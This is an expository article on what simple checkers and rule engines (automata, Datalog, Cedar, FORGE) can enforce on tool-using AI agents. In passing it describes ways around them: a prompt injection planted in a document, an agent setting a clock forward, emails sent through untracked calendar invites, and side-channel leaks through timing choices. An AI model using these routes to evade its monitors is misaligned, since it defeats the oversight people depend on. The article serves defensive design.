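# What a Simple Checker Can Verify About a General-Purpose AI System

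## What a less expressive checker is and why people build one

A checker is a program or circuit that examines another system's output or proposed action and accepts or rejects it. A less expressive checker is built in a formalism that cannot express every computation, such as a fixed arrangement of logic gates or a rule language without loops. Designers choose this restriction so that the checker reaches a decision on every input and people can work out in advance what it will accept. The restriction also means that the checker cannot answer many questions. Computer scientists have long used such checkers to protect operating systems and to run untrusted code, and some designers now put them around AI systems that are far more capable than the checker.

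*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example of an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that it can call. The agent acts for a user through two tools, one that sends an email and one that transfers money. It must obey three rules: it may not exceed a fixed daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, it may not send anything after the user revokes access, and it may never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. The third rule is harder to check than the other two, though it sounds about as simple. The cap and the revocation take only bookkeeping, but whether an email contains personal data depends on what its text means, and Ray leaves that judgement to a fallible classifier.

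### How general an AI agent is

A formalism is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation a computer can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most general-purpose programming languages are Turing-complete. An assistant that is allowed to write and run Python scripts is therefore Turing-complete through Python, whatever the limits of its own neural network. This argument is probably enough for the purposes of oversight.

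It is less clear whether the network on its own is Turing-complete, meaning that it can simulate a Turing machine, the abstract computer with an endless tape that Alan Turing described in 1936. Researchers proved in 2021 that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, can do this. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, object that most such proofs construct a different transformer for each maximum input length. They prove that a single fixed transformer which calculates with a fixed number of digits is not Turing-complete. On long enough inputs, its encoding of word positions starts to repeat and its smallest attention weights round to zero, so it cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. Adding a loop, a memory and a few simple tools makes the system Turing-complete, because each pass through the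 loop carries out one step of a Turing machine and the memory serves as the tape. In their test on 1,300 arithmetic expressions, the looped versions of three models beat the same models' single-shot answers by 18 to 35 percentage points once an expression had 30 operators. On short expressions the looped versions sometimes did worse, since each extra step is another chance for error.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) demonstrates Turing-completeness with a simpler setup. The researchers found a prompt under which an open Llama 4 model correctly executed all 1,857 rules of a simple universal computer, reading through a small window that slides along an ever-growing string of text. The string serves as external memory, so this result does not contradict Qiao and colleagues. Networks with random weights could do the same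 once the researchers had trained a suitable encoding of the symbols. Turing-completeness is therefore easy to achieve and is not a sign of intelligence.

No real machine has an endless tape. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle someone could answer any question about its behaviour by going through all of them. But a single kilobyte already allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states that the safety question for one fixed finite system is decidable, meaning that some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time, but that in the worst case the computation needed is infeasible. People therefore still treat computers as Turing-complete, because the idealisation, though false, predicts quite well what analysts can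 and cannot find out.

### A ladder of expressive power

The least expressive checker is a fixed circuit, which has a set number of input wires and logic gates and no loops or storage. It reaches a verdict in the time a signal takes to cross its longest chain of gates. Any question about which inputs it accepts can be answered, if only by trying them all. A circuit can refuse a single transfer above a cap, but it cannot enforce a daily cap unless another component supplies the running total, because it has nowhere to store one. Enforcement then depends on that component too.

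A finite automaton adds a fixed set of states and moves between them as actions arrive. The revocation rule needs two states, "access in force" and "access revoked", and each action takes one table lookup. Analysis is still easy. Searching a finite graph shows whether any sequence of actions leads to a refusal, and standard procedures can decide whether two automata enforce the same rule. A daily cap of 1,000 dollars for one recipient, counted in cents, needs about 100,000 states, but no finite set of states is enough for an unlimited number of recipients.

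That requires a counter for each recipient and day, and Ray shows that whether the rules can be analyzed depends on how they use these counters. If the counters only go up, and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number, a program can decide whether a given set of rules ever forbids anything, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rules. The program can stop counting once a total passes the cap, because its exact value no longer matters. It also needs to follow only one recipient to find a possible violation, because one recipient's total has no effect on another's. If two counters can also go down, and the rules can test them for zero, the question becomes undecidable, because two such counters can simulate any computer. Rules that compare rising counters with each other can also make it undecidable. The checker can still handle each action promptly, but no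 program can determine, for every such set of rules, whether the rules ever forbid anything.

Further up the ladder are rule languages whose programs always terminate. The standard example is Datalog, which came out of database research. A Datalog program consists of facts and if-then rules, such as "X may receive email if X is approved" and "Y is approved if X is approved and X vouches for Y". A rule may refer to itself, so a chain of vouching can be any length. But no rule can create a new object, so a finite set of names yields only finitely many facts. The evaluator adds facts until nothing new follows, then stops. For a fixed set of rules, the time this takes is polynomial in the number of facts supplied. The ordering of the ladder is loose here, since plain Datalog cannot add up payments, which counters can do easily. Guaranteed termination also does not make every question about a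 program decidable. No procedure can decide, for every pair of Datalog programs, whether they always give the same answers.

Turing-complete languages are the most expressive. A checker written in Python, for example, can express any rule that a computer can test. But the language doesn't guarantee that the checker will ever reach a verdict, and Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, limits what anyone can learn about such a checker in advance.

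### Rice's theorem

The theorem rests on the halting problem. No program can take an arbitrary program and input and always determine correctly whether the run will finish. If one could, somebody could use it to write a second program that reads any program's text, checks whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

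Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended this from halting to nearly everything else. In its usual modern form the theorem concerns partial computable functions, the functions that programs compute, including programs that give no answer on some inputs. Let P be a set of such functions, with at least one function in it and at least one outside it. Then no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and decide whether the function it computes belongs to P. (Rice's own version is about the sets of numbers that programs list.)

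The proof shows that a decider for P could be used to decide halting. Assume the function that is undefined on every input is outside P; if it is in P, the same argument works for the complement of P. Let b be a program whose function is in P. To find out whether a program a halts on input i, write a program t that takes an input j, runs a on i, discards the result, and then runs b on j. If a halts on i, t computes the same function as b, which is in P. If a does not halt on i, t never produces an output, so its function is outside P. We could therefore use the decider's answer for t to determine whether a halts on i, but no program can do this for every a and i, so the decider cannot exist.

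In the assistant's case, t could be a script that runs an arbitrary program and then emails the user's passport number to a stranger. The script sends that email only if the program halts, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

Rice's theorem applies to the checker as well as to the system it checks, which is the main reason to write the checker in a less expressive language. If its rules are written in a Turing-complete language, no general method can determine whether they ever approve a transfer above the cap. Rice showed on the last page of his paper that the problem remains for programs that always halt, and even for primitive recursive programs, which are roughly those in which every loop has a limit fixed before it starts.

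### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Rice himself remarked that there will be "special methods for particular functions". For example, a careful person can prove that a ten-line script adds up transfers and stops at the cap.

The theorem also doesn't cover facts about a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. A checker can likewise tell whether a script mentions the transfer tool by name. But such facts are only a proxy for behaviour, since a script might assemble the tool's name while it runs.

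The theorem also doesn't apply to checks of a single actual run. When the assistant asks to transfer 200 dollars, the checker adds 200 to that recipient's total for the day and compares the result with the cap. It doesn't need to predict anything or use the reasoning behind the request, however complex.

A checker may also be allowed to refuse good cases. The decider in Rice's theorem must be right both when it accepts and when it refuses. A checker that accepts only scripts without loops, or only programs that come with a proof, will refuse many harmless programs, but it can still be right every time it accepts.

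### Traces and the shape of a rule

Checks of actual runs need some vocabulary. A trace is the sequence of actions a system takes in one run, and a rule, for this purpose, is the set of traces it allows. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions in use today (for sequences of program states, though nothing here turns on that). A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows at some definite point. If an infinite trace σ breaks the rule P, then after some finite number i of steps the damage is beyond repair, whatever follows:

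$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\, \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Here σᵢ stands for the first i steps of σ, and β for any continuation. A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, and no finite part of a trace can violate it, because every finite trace α has some continuation that satisfies the rule:

$$\forall \alpha\, \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

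"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property, because however late the confirmation is, it may still come. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Nothing goes out until the user approves, and the user does approve" combines one of each. Adding a deadline to the payment example, as in "A confirmation follows within an hour", makes it a safety property. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) similarly replaces "nobody waits forever" with a maximum waiting time.

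All three of the assistant's rules are safety properties. The form of the rule about personal data therefore suits a simple checker, but it is hard to tell whether a given email breaks that rule.

A checker is sound if it never approves a violation of its stated rule. Soundness alone is of little use, since a checker that refuses everything is sound. Designers therefore also want a checker to be permissive, meaning that it seldom refuses something the rule allows. Ray defines the ideal case as a "transparent" checker, which never blocks or alters an action in a compliant trace. When a checker cannot establish what happened, its designers often fall back on over-approximation, treating everything that might have happened as if it did. For example, to keep private files from leaking, a checker could forbid all sending once the assistant has read any file. This is sound, but it also blocks harmless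 replies such as "Thursday works for me".

Soundness is relative to the specification, the formal statement of the rule, which may not match what people meant. If the cap applies to each account, the assistant can pay a fraudster with ten accounts ten times the cap even though the checker works correctly.

### Anderson's three requirements

A sound rule is no use if the system can go around the checker. The classic treatment of that problem is Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that a hostile user could write and run any program on it. Their answer was the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. They set three requirements:

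- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it every time, without exception.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equates this with being capable of proof.

GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, shows how a system can fail. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Anderson did not think that hiring people to break in could replace analysis. If such a team fails, the system's security is still unknown, and at the time the panel knew of no team that had failed.

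Anderson asks for a small checker, which is not quite the same as a less expressive one. A short program in a Turing-complete language can be hard to understand, and a circuit with a million gates is hard to read even though it is less expressive. But both restrictions are meant to produce a checker that people can examine.

Even a perfect monitor relies on things outside it. Anderson lists the correct identification of users, the physical protection of the machine, secure communications and working hardware. Everything that must work correctly for a checker's verdict to be reliable is its trusted base. For the assistant's daily cap, this includes a clock, which is explicit in Ray's version of the rule. An assistant that could set the clock forward could renew its allowance at any time.

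The monitor in these examples examines an action before it takes effect. Other checkers examine a claimed proof, such as one supplied with a script to show that the script can never exceed the cap. Others examine a computation, as when a customer wants evidence that a rented server ran the program whose result it returned. Some proposals would have a checker examine what an AI chip is running and for whom.

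## Rules that can be enforced by watching actions one at a time

A monitor that watches a system's actions one at a time has access only to the system's past actions and the action the system is about to take. It has no access to later actions, or to what the system would have done with other inputs. Schneider proved that if such a monitor can respond only by halting the system, every rule it can enforce is a safety property.

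### Why halting enforces only safety properties

The proof follows from the monitor's limits. The monitor judges only the trace in progress, so the rule must be a test P that each trace passes or fails on its own. A system that can produce the set of traces T then complies exactly when every one of them passes:

$$\forall t \in T:\ P(t)$$

The system may also stop at any moment. If the trace so far fails the test, the monitor can't let the system continue just because a later action might make the trace pass, since there may be no later action. So once a trace fails, all its continuations must fail too. And because the monitor has to halt the system at some definite step, a trace that breaks the rule must already fail after finitely many actions. Any rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

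A monitor that can only halt a system cannot enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." If it halts the system while a payment is waiting for its confirmation, the confirmation will never come, and if it lets the system run, it might wait forever. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. The monitor can halt the seller for doing anything other than providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because if the seller does nothing, there is no action to stop.

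Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, including one or more starting states, a set of input symbols (here, the actions), and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and action. If an action leaves no possible next state, the monitor halts the system. Unlike a finite automaton, a security automaton may have infinitely many states. It accepts any trace, finite or infinite, in which every action leaves at least one possible next state.

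The automaton for the revocation rule can be drawn as two circles. The left circle, "access in force", is the starting state. An arrow labelled "any action except revoke" loops from it back to itself, and an arrow labelled "revoke" leads to the right circle, "access revoked". The right circle's only arrow, labelled "any action except send", loops back to itself. Because the right circle has no arrow for "send", the monitor stops any attempt to send after the revocation.

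An automaton can fully enforce a rule only if its labels cover every action the rule is meant to govern. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deeply hidden, and that "send" has to cover them all. For example, if the assistant can create a calendar entry that emails an invitation to every guest, an automaton that watches only the email tool will miss those emails.

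These monitors combine easily. If several run together and any one of them can halt the system, they enforce all their rules, so a designer can write and analyse one small automaton per rule. Monitors can also enforce rules that nobody could check in advance. For example, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever overwrite the part of the disk from which the computer starts, but a monitor can stop the attempt when it happens.

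### Safety properties that are still out of reach

Schneider's theorem sets an upper limit on what monitors can enforce, but they cannot enforce everything within that limit. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives several reasons. One is that the monitor's test has to be computable, a condition Viswanathan had added in 2000. If the monitor can read the program's text when the run begins, the policy "the program eventually halts" formally meets the three conditions, because a monitor whose test did not have to be computable could reject a program that never halts at its first step. A real monitor would have to solve the halting problem to do this.

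The monitor's own response can also break the rule. For example, a rule may require a program to write a log entry before it ends. If the program tries to end without one, and the monitor can only end the program, the rule is broken whether or not the monitor acts.

Sometimes the monitor detects a violation too late. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to a second program. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor can detect the violation, but two programs already have the resource. To reject a false announcement in time, the monitor would have to determine whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is undecidable.

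Time causes a similar problem. The one-hour deadline makes the confirmation rule a safety property, but not an enforceable one. The violation happens when the hour passes, and no monitor can stop the clock. Schneider noted this, and added that a limit counted in the system's own steps could be enforced, because a halted system takes no more steps.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) turned this observation into an exact theorem in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and observable ones, such as clock ticks and equipment failures, which it can only record. A monitor can enforce their rule forbidding any login for three time units after a failure, because the violation would be a login, which is controllable. It can't enforce a rule requiring a delivery within three time units of each request, because the violation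 would be a clock tick. Just before that tick, the system could still deliver on time, so the monitor has no reason to halt it, and just after the tick it is too late.

Their theorem gives three conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for a rule to be enforceable. Every violation must become irreparable at a controllable action, a program must be able to decide whether a finite trace can still be part of a compliant one, and the rule must allow the system to do nothing. For rules written as finite automata, a program can check these conditions, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and the time needed may still grow exponentially. If the automaton also has a stack, which stores an unlimited list that can be read back in reverse, the problem is undecidable even when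 every action is controllable.

### Holding actions back

A monitor that can do more than halt the system can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. Such a monitor can hold back a doubtful action, let the program continue as if the action had succeeded, and release it once the whole sequence turns out to be valid. Databases handle transactions similarly, making a group of changes visible only when the group is complete.

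This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite trace satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the trace's finite beginnings satisfy it. The monitor can then release actions each time the trace reaches a valid point. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". (The monitor also needs to be able to decide whether a finite trace is valid, and doing nothing must be allowed.)

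The confirmation rule is a renewal property if one confirmation can cover all earlier payments. The monitor holds each payment until a confirmation arrives and then releases both. If each payment needs its own confirmation, the method can fail. Ligatti and colleagues show this with resources that a program opens and must later close. The equivalent trace for payments is pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first action at least one payment is always unconfirmed. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where the trace so far is valid, and it holds everything back forever, even though the full trace complies with the rule.

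A more practical difficulty is that many actions take effect only when they reach the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. A monitor cannot hold the email back until it sees whether the program misuses the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Similarly, a bank will not confirm a payment it has not received.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) lets the monitor's powers differ from action to action. The monitor may be able to both insert and suppress some actions, such as opening a file, but only insert others, such as an extra delay. It may only be able to suppress an action, which is how the paper classes sending an email, or only observe it. The halting monitor, the edit automaton and the monitor of Basin and colleagues are special cases of this model. Whether a monitor can enforce a rule depends on which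 of these powers it has over the actions the rule mentions.

### Actions that cannot be taken back

Ray applies this theory to AI agents, whose actions are often irreversible. Ray's monitor is a gate between the agent and its tools. It must decide whether to allow each action before the action takes effect, and it can't hold an action back to release later. Unlike Schneider's monitor, it can refuse a single action and let the agent continue.

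Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule permits at least one trace, the rule is a safety property, and an automaton of the gate's type can recognise the permitted histories. A permitted history is a finite trace that does not yet contain a violation. To enforce such a rule, the gate runs the automaton and refuses any action that would lead to a forbidden history.

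Conversely, a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a rule is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace breaks the rule even though each of its finite beginnings could still continue into a compliant trace. If the agent proposes the actions of that trace one by one, the history plus the proposed action is always the beginning of some compliant trace. A transparent gate never blocks an action in a compliant trace, so it has to allow every one of these actions. The resulting trace breaks the rule, so the gate isn't sound. A gate that decides partly at random can't enforce such a rule either.

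In the confirmation example, a trace is bad if a payment is never confirmed. If the gate allows the payment, the money has gone and the confirmation may never come. If the gate refuses it, it has blocked a payment that might have been confirmed a minute later. Replacing the payment doesn't help either, because a different action alters a compliant trace and an equivalent payment might also never be confirmed.

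A designer can still achieve part of the rule's purpose with a safety property such as "No second payment to a recipient while the first is unconfirmed." The gate can enforce this by refusing the second payment. Doing so limits the loss to one unconfirmed payment per recipient but delays some legitimate payments.

The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to any yes-or-no questions in the rule. Bookkeeping supplies these answers for the cap and the revocation, but the classifier for personal data can make mistakes, so the theorem does not cover the personal-data rule. The theorem also assumes that a refusal has no effect on the world. In practice, an agent may respond to a refusal by proposing a different action.

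### How much the monitor has to remember

The theory so far allows the monitor as much memory as it needs. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked which rules a monitor can still enforce if it records only the set of actions it has allowed, without their order or number. Fong shows that it can enforce fewer rules, using the example of a rule that permits four actions only in the order a, b, c, d or the order b, a, d, c. Once a and b have both happened, the monitor's record is the same whichever came first. To permit both orders, it must allow either c or d next, so it also allows a, b, d, c, which the rule forbids.

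Even so, such a monitor can enforce several rules that organisations use. One is the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open those of a competitor. Another rule sorts programs by what they do. In one scheme, a program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files.

A checker that keeps only the set of past actions can enforce the assistant's revocation rule, because it only has to check whether "revoke" is in the set. If the user can restore access later, the checker can no longer enforce the rule, since the set doesn't show whether the revocation or the restoration came last. It also can't enforce the daily cap, because two transfers of 200 dollars to the same person leave the same entry as one, unless each transfer has its own identifier.

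Tawbi, Debbabi and Talhi (2008), in *Execution monitoring enforcement under memory-limitation constraints*, limit the size of the record instead. They use bounded history automata and draw on the theory of locally testable properties, which depend only on how a trace begins and ends and on which blocks of actions, up to some fixed length, occur in it. A monitor can enforce a rule such as "never send an email directly after opening a private file" with a small window of recent actions. But a monitor that kept only the last ten actions couldn't enforce the revocation rule, because after ten more actions its record would no longer include the revocation. Adding one bit, set at the revocation and never cleared, solves the problem, so what a monitor stores can matter more than how much it stores.

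### The daily cap in numbers

Suppose the cap is 1,000 dollars, Ray's gate keeps one counter for each recipient and day, and the assistant makes these requests, all for the same recipient:

| Request | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 400 | 0 | 400 | allow | 400 |
| Monday, 350 | 400 | 750 | allow | 750 |
| Monday, 200 | 750 | 950 | allow | 950 |
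| Monday, 75 | 950 | 1,025 | refuse | 950 |
| Monday, 50 | 950 | 1,000 | allow | 1,000 |
| Tuesday, 300 | 0 | 300 | allow | 300 |

The refused request for 75 dollars does not count towards the total, so the later request for 50 still fits. On Tuesday the gate starts a new counter, so Monday's counter never has to go down, which keeps the rule easy to analyse. But the storage required grows with the number of recipients and days. If twenty recipients are paid every day for a year, the gate needs 7,300 counters, unless it deletes those for past days.

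Designers also want to analyse a set of rules before using it. A basic test is whether the rules are trivial, meaning they never forbid anything. Someone who wants to limit daily transfers might mistakenly write "refuse if the day's count is above ten and below five". The gate would run this rule without error but never refuse a transfer.

As long as the rules compare rising counters only with fixed numbers, a program can find such mistakes. To let it stop counting, Ray replaces each counter's value n by

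$$\min\{n,\ C+1\}$$

where C is the largest number that any rule compares with that counter. In the faulty rule C is ten, so the count can take only twelve values, from 0 to 11, and none of them is both above ten and below five. For the daily cap in whole dollars, C is 1,000 and there are 1,002 values. The last of these, 1,001, stands for every total over the cap, since none of them can come back under it. A first transfer of 5,000 dollars counts as 1,001 and leads to the same refusal. The search finds this refusal after one action, so the rule is not trivial.

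Several counters together can have a very large number of combined values. For example, five overall quotas of 1,000 each, for five kinds of resource, give 1,002⁵, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. But a search that guesses a sequence of actions step by step has to store only the five current values and the number of steps taken, which fit in about 100 bits. By a standard theorem, an ordinary program can do the same search without guessing, using roughly the square of that memory. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, although the search may take a very long time.

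For counters that can also go down, Ray proves undecidability using a Minsky machine, a simple computer that can carry out any computation with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add one to a counter, or test whether a counter is zero and subtract one if it isn't, and then move to another instruction. Ray builds a rule whose automaton has one state for each instruction, executes one instruction at every "tick" action, and treats the halt instruction as the forbidden state. The rule forbids something if and only if the machine halts, so a program that could detect every trivial rule would also solve the halting problem.

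Comparisons between rising counters cause the same problem. If one counter records money received and another records money spent, both only rise, but their difference can rise and fall. Testing whether the counters are equal amounts to testing whether that difference is zero, and two such pairs are enough to simulate a Minsky machine. A designer who wants rules that a program can analyse therefore has to be careful even with a simple-looking rule such as "never spend more than has come in".

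### Secrecy compares several possible runs

Unlike all of these rules, secrecy can't be tested one trace at a time. Suppose the assistant has access to its user's medical file and emails a colleague to propose a meeting, choosing Thursday if the user is ill and Friday if the user is well. A colleague who has noticed the pattern learns whether the user is ill from an email that contains no personal data. Neither email is a breach on its own, so the leak can be detected only by comparing the two possible runs.

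A second assistant tosses a coin to choose the day, so its emails reveal nothing. It has four possible runs (ill and Thursday, ill and Friday, well and Thursday, well and Friday), and the leaking assistant has just two of these. A monitor that judges each run separately and accepts all four must therefore also accept both runs of the leaking assistant. Schneider makes the general point that removing some of a system's possible runs can never make it violate a safety property, but can make it violate secrecy.

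Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later named rules of this kind "hyperproperties". A property is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by the set of all traces it can produce. Secrecy cannot be restated as a property, although every property can be restated as a hyperproperty.

To protect a secret, a monitor therefore has to forbid more than the leaks themselves, for instance by blocking all email once the assistant has opened the medical file. Schneider notes that such monitors enforce a stricter rule, itself a safety property, that implies secrecy. This rule also covers leaks through silence. If an assistant answers only when the user is well, not answering reveals an illness and leaves the monitor no email to inspect. Under the stricter rule, no answer goes out whether the user is well or ill. To block fewer harmless emails,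 deployed monitors often label data and restrict only the actions that the labelled data may have influenced.

Designers can also protect a secret by changing what the system receives. Hamlen and colleagues consider a directory that contains a secret file, and a rule that a program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. A monitor that ran a second copy of the program without the file and compared the two might have to wait indefinitely, because two copies can behave equivalently without matching step for step. Rewriting the program before it runs is much easier. The rewriter changes every request for the directory's contents so that the answer leaves out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it, so the rewriter doesn't need to identify which programs would have leaked the secret. The same approach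 would keep the medical file away from the assistant, but the assistant then couldn't help the user with anything that depends on the file.

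## Rule engines that approve or refuse an AI agent's actions

A rule engine for AI agents is a monitor with its own language for writing rules. It sits between the agent and its tools, and people can read and change its rules without editing the agent's code. The engines in use differ mainly in what a rule can refer to. In some engines, a rule can refer only to the current request, while in others it can also refer to the log of earlier actions or a record of the data that may have influenced the request.

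### One email through a rule engine

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine called FORGE. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants in the hope that the model will obey it as if the user had written it. The injected text is an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file, and then tries to send the email.

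FORGE intercepts the tool call before the email is sent. It finds the message in which the model proposed the call and waits until its record of the session includes everything that led to that message. It then writes three kinds of Datalog facts. Some describe the action, for example that it sends data to an outside address. Others describe whose authority the agent is using, which FORGE takes from login credentials, not from anything the model wrote. The rest describe the history, in this case that the email depends on both the supplier's document and the confidential file.

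Next, the engine derives every further fact that follows from the rules. If one of these is a denial, FORGE blocks the email and returns an explanation to the agent, even if another rule allows it. If some rule allows the email and none denies it, FORGE releases it. If no rule applies, FORGE follows the operator's default. When a tool returns a result, FORGE adds it to the record, where it can affect later decisions. In the example, a rule denies outside emails that depend on both untrusted and confidential material, so FORGE blocks the email.

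FORGE's guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every action that the rules should govern, which is Anderson's second requirement, and if its facts correctly describe what happened. No rule applies to an action that reaches the outside world by a route FORGE doesn't cover.

### Cedar and rules about a single request

Cedar is a rule language from Amazon Web Services. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by certain users on certain objects under stated conditions. The engine refuses a request if no rule permits it or if any rule forbids it, even when other rules permit it.

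*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule language, also called Cedar, that leaves out general loops. Most operations take constant time, and those that go through a list take time proportional to its length, so every evaluation ends. On three example applications, Cedar reached decisions 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego, a popular rule language based on Datalog.

The restriction also lets a program analyse the rules. Suppose an administrator wants to know whether a new set of rules permits exactly the same requests as the old one. Cedar's tools write a formula that is true for any request that one set permits and the other refuses. They pass this formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver finds such values, they describe a request on which the two sets differ. If it proves that none exist, the sets are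 equivalent. Cedar's designers chose its features so that this question is decidable, which it is not for Datalog.

This kind of analysis can catch mistakes that are easy to miss. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 units. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but the new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused. The analysis shows that the new rule is more permissive.

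Cedar's own code could contain errors too. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how its developers wrote the engine twice, first as a short model in Lean, a language in which people can also prove theorems about their programs, and then as a fast production version in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines, the proofs about it 5,714, and the production code 15,693. The developers proved that evaluation always ends, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a matching "forbid" rule always takes precedence. They also proved that rules which pass Cedar's validator, a program that checks rules before use, never cause a type error. Without this check, a "forbid" rule with a misspelt attribute would forbid nothing, because the engine ignores any rule that produces an error.

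The attempt to prove these theorems exposed four bugs in the validator, one of which could have kept it running forever. The developers then ran the Lean model and the Rust production code on millions of random inputs and compared the answers. These and related tests found 21 more bugs. The theorems hold for the Lean model, but only testing shows that the Rust code behaves the same way, so the Rust code remains in the trusted base.

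*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) extended the proofs to the analysis tools. Once the framework existed, Torlak took one working day to verify five analyses that AWS uses in a service. A tool built on these analyses was tested on eight example applications. It solved each query in under 40 milliseconds and found possible mistakes in the rules of three of them. The SMT solver is still part of the trusted base.

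AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore, its service for running AI agents. The rule-checking feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway checks every tool call that passes through it. A rule can combine facts from the user's login token, which the model can't alter, with the arguments the model wrote. For example, it can permit a discount only if the token identifies a platinum customer and the order is for at least 50 items. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out those the rules would always refuse.

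Administrators can also describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. The analysis then rejects some faulty translations, such as a rule that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum and therefore permits nothing. It can't detect a rule that is consistent but isn't what the administrator meant. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) reports that AWS added checks for prompt injections and sensitive data in June 2026. These checks rely on fallible judgements about content.

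The research system Progent takes a similar approach to Cedar. It compares each tool call with rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. Palumbo and colleagues note that Progent's rules can't track chains of influence from one action to another.

### Adding a memory

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so it can enforce a daily cap only if another component supplies the running total.

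AWS released an extension called Dogwood in 2026 to fill this gap. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a Dogwood rule can depend on whether something happened within a period, how often it happened, how many different values occurred, or what the values add up to. The interpreter works this out from a log of past events and passes the result to Cedar as an extra field of the request.

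Rules that depend on earlier calls can fail in a new way when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose the cap is 5,000 dollars and the agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through, whereas the engine refuses the third if the rule adds up requests. Counting requests is the sound choice, though it also counts transfers that later fail.

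Cedar's automatic analysis doesn't work on rules that refer to the past, as Dogwood's can, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Ray's theorem suggests that automatic analysis is still possible for some of these rules, because a program can analyse caps whose counters only go up. But the theorem doesn't cover a total over the last 24 hours, which also goes down as old transfers drop out of the window. Dogwood doesn't yet support windows that follow the calendar, which the assistant's daily cap requires, but they are planned.

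### Rules about what influenced an action

A log shows which actions came before an email, but not which of them affected it. If several agents work at the same time, an event can come earlier in the log and have no influence at all. FORGE therefore records a graph of events, with an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. Its rules can follow these arrows over any number of steps. An event counts as tainted if it is untrusted input or if it depends on a tainted event, and FORGE tracks confidential material in the same way. The rule that blocked the email is then a single line of Datalog:

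```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

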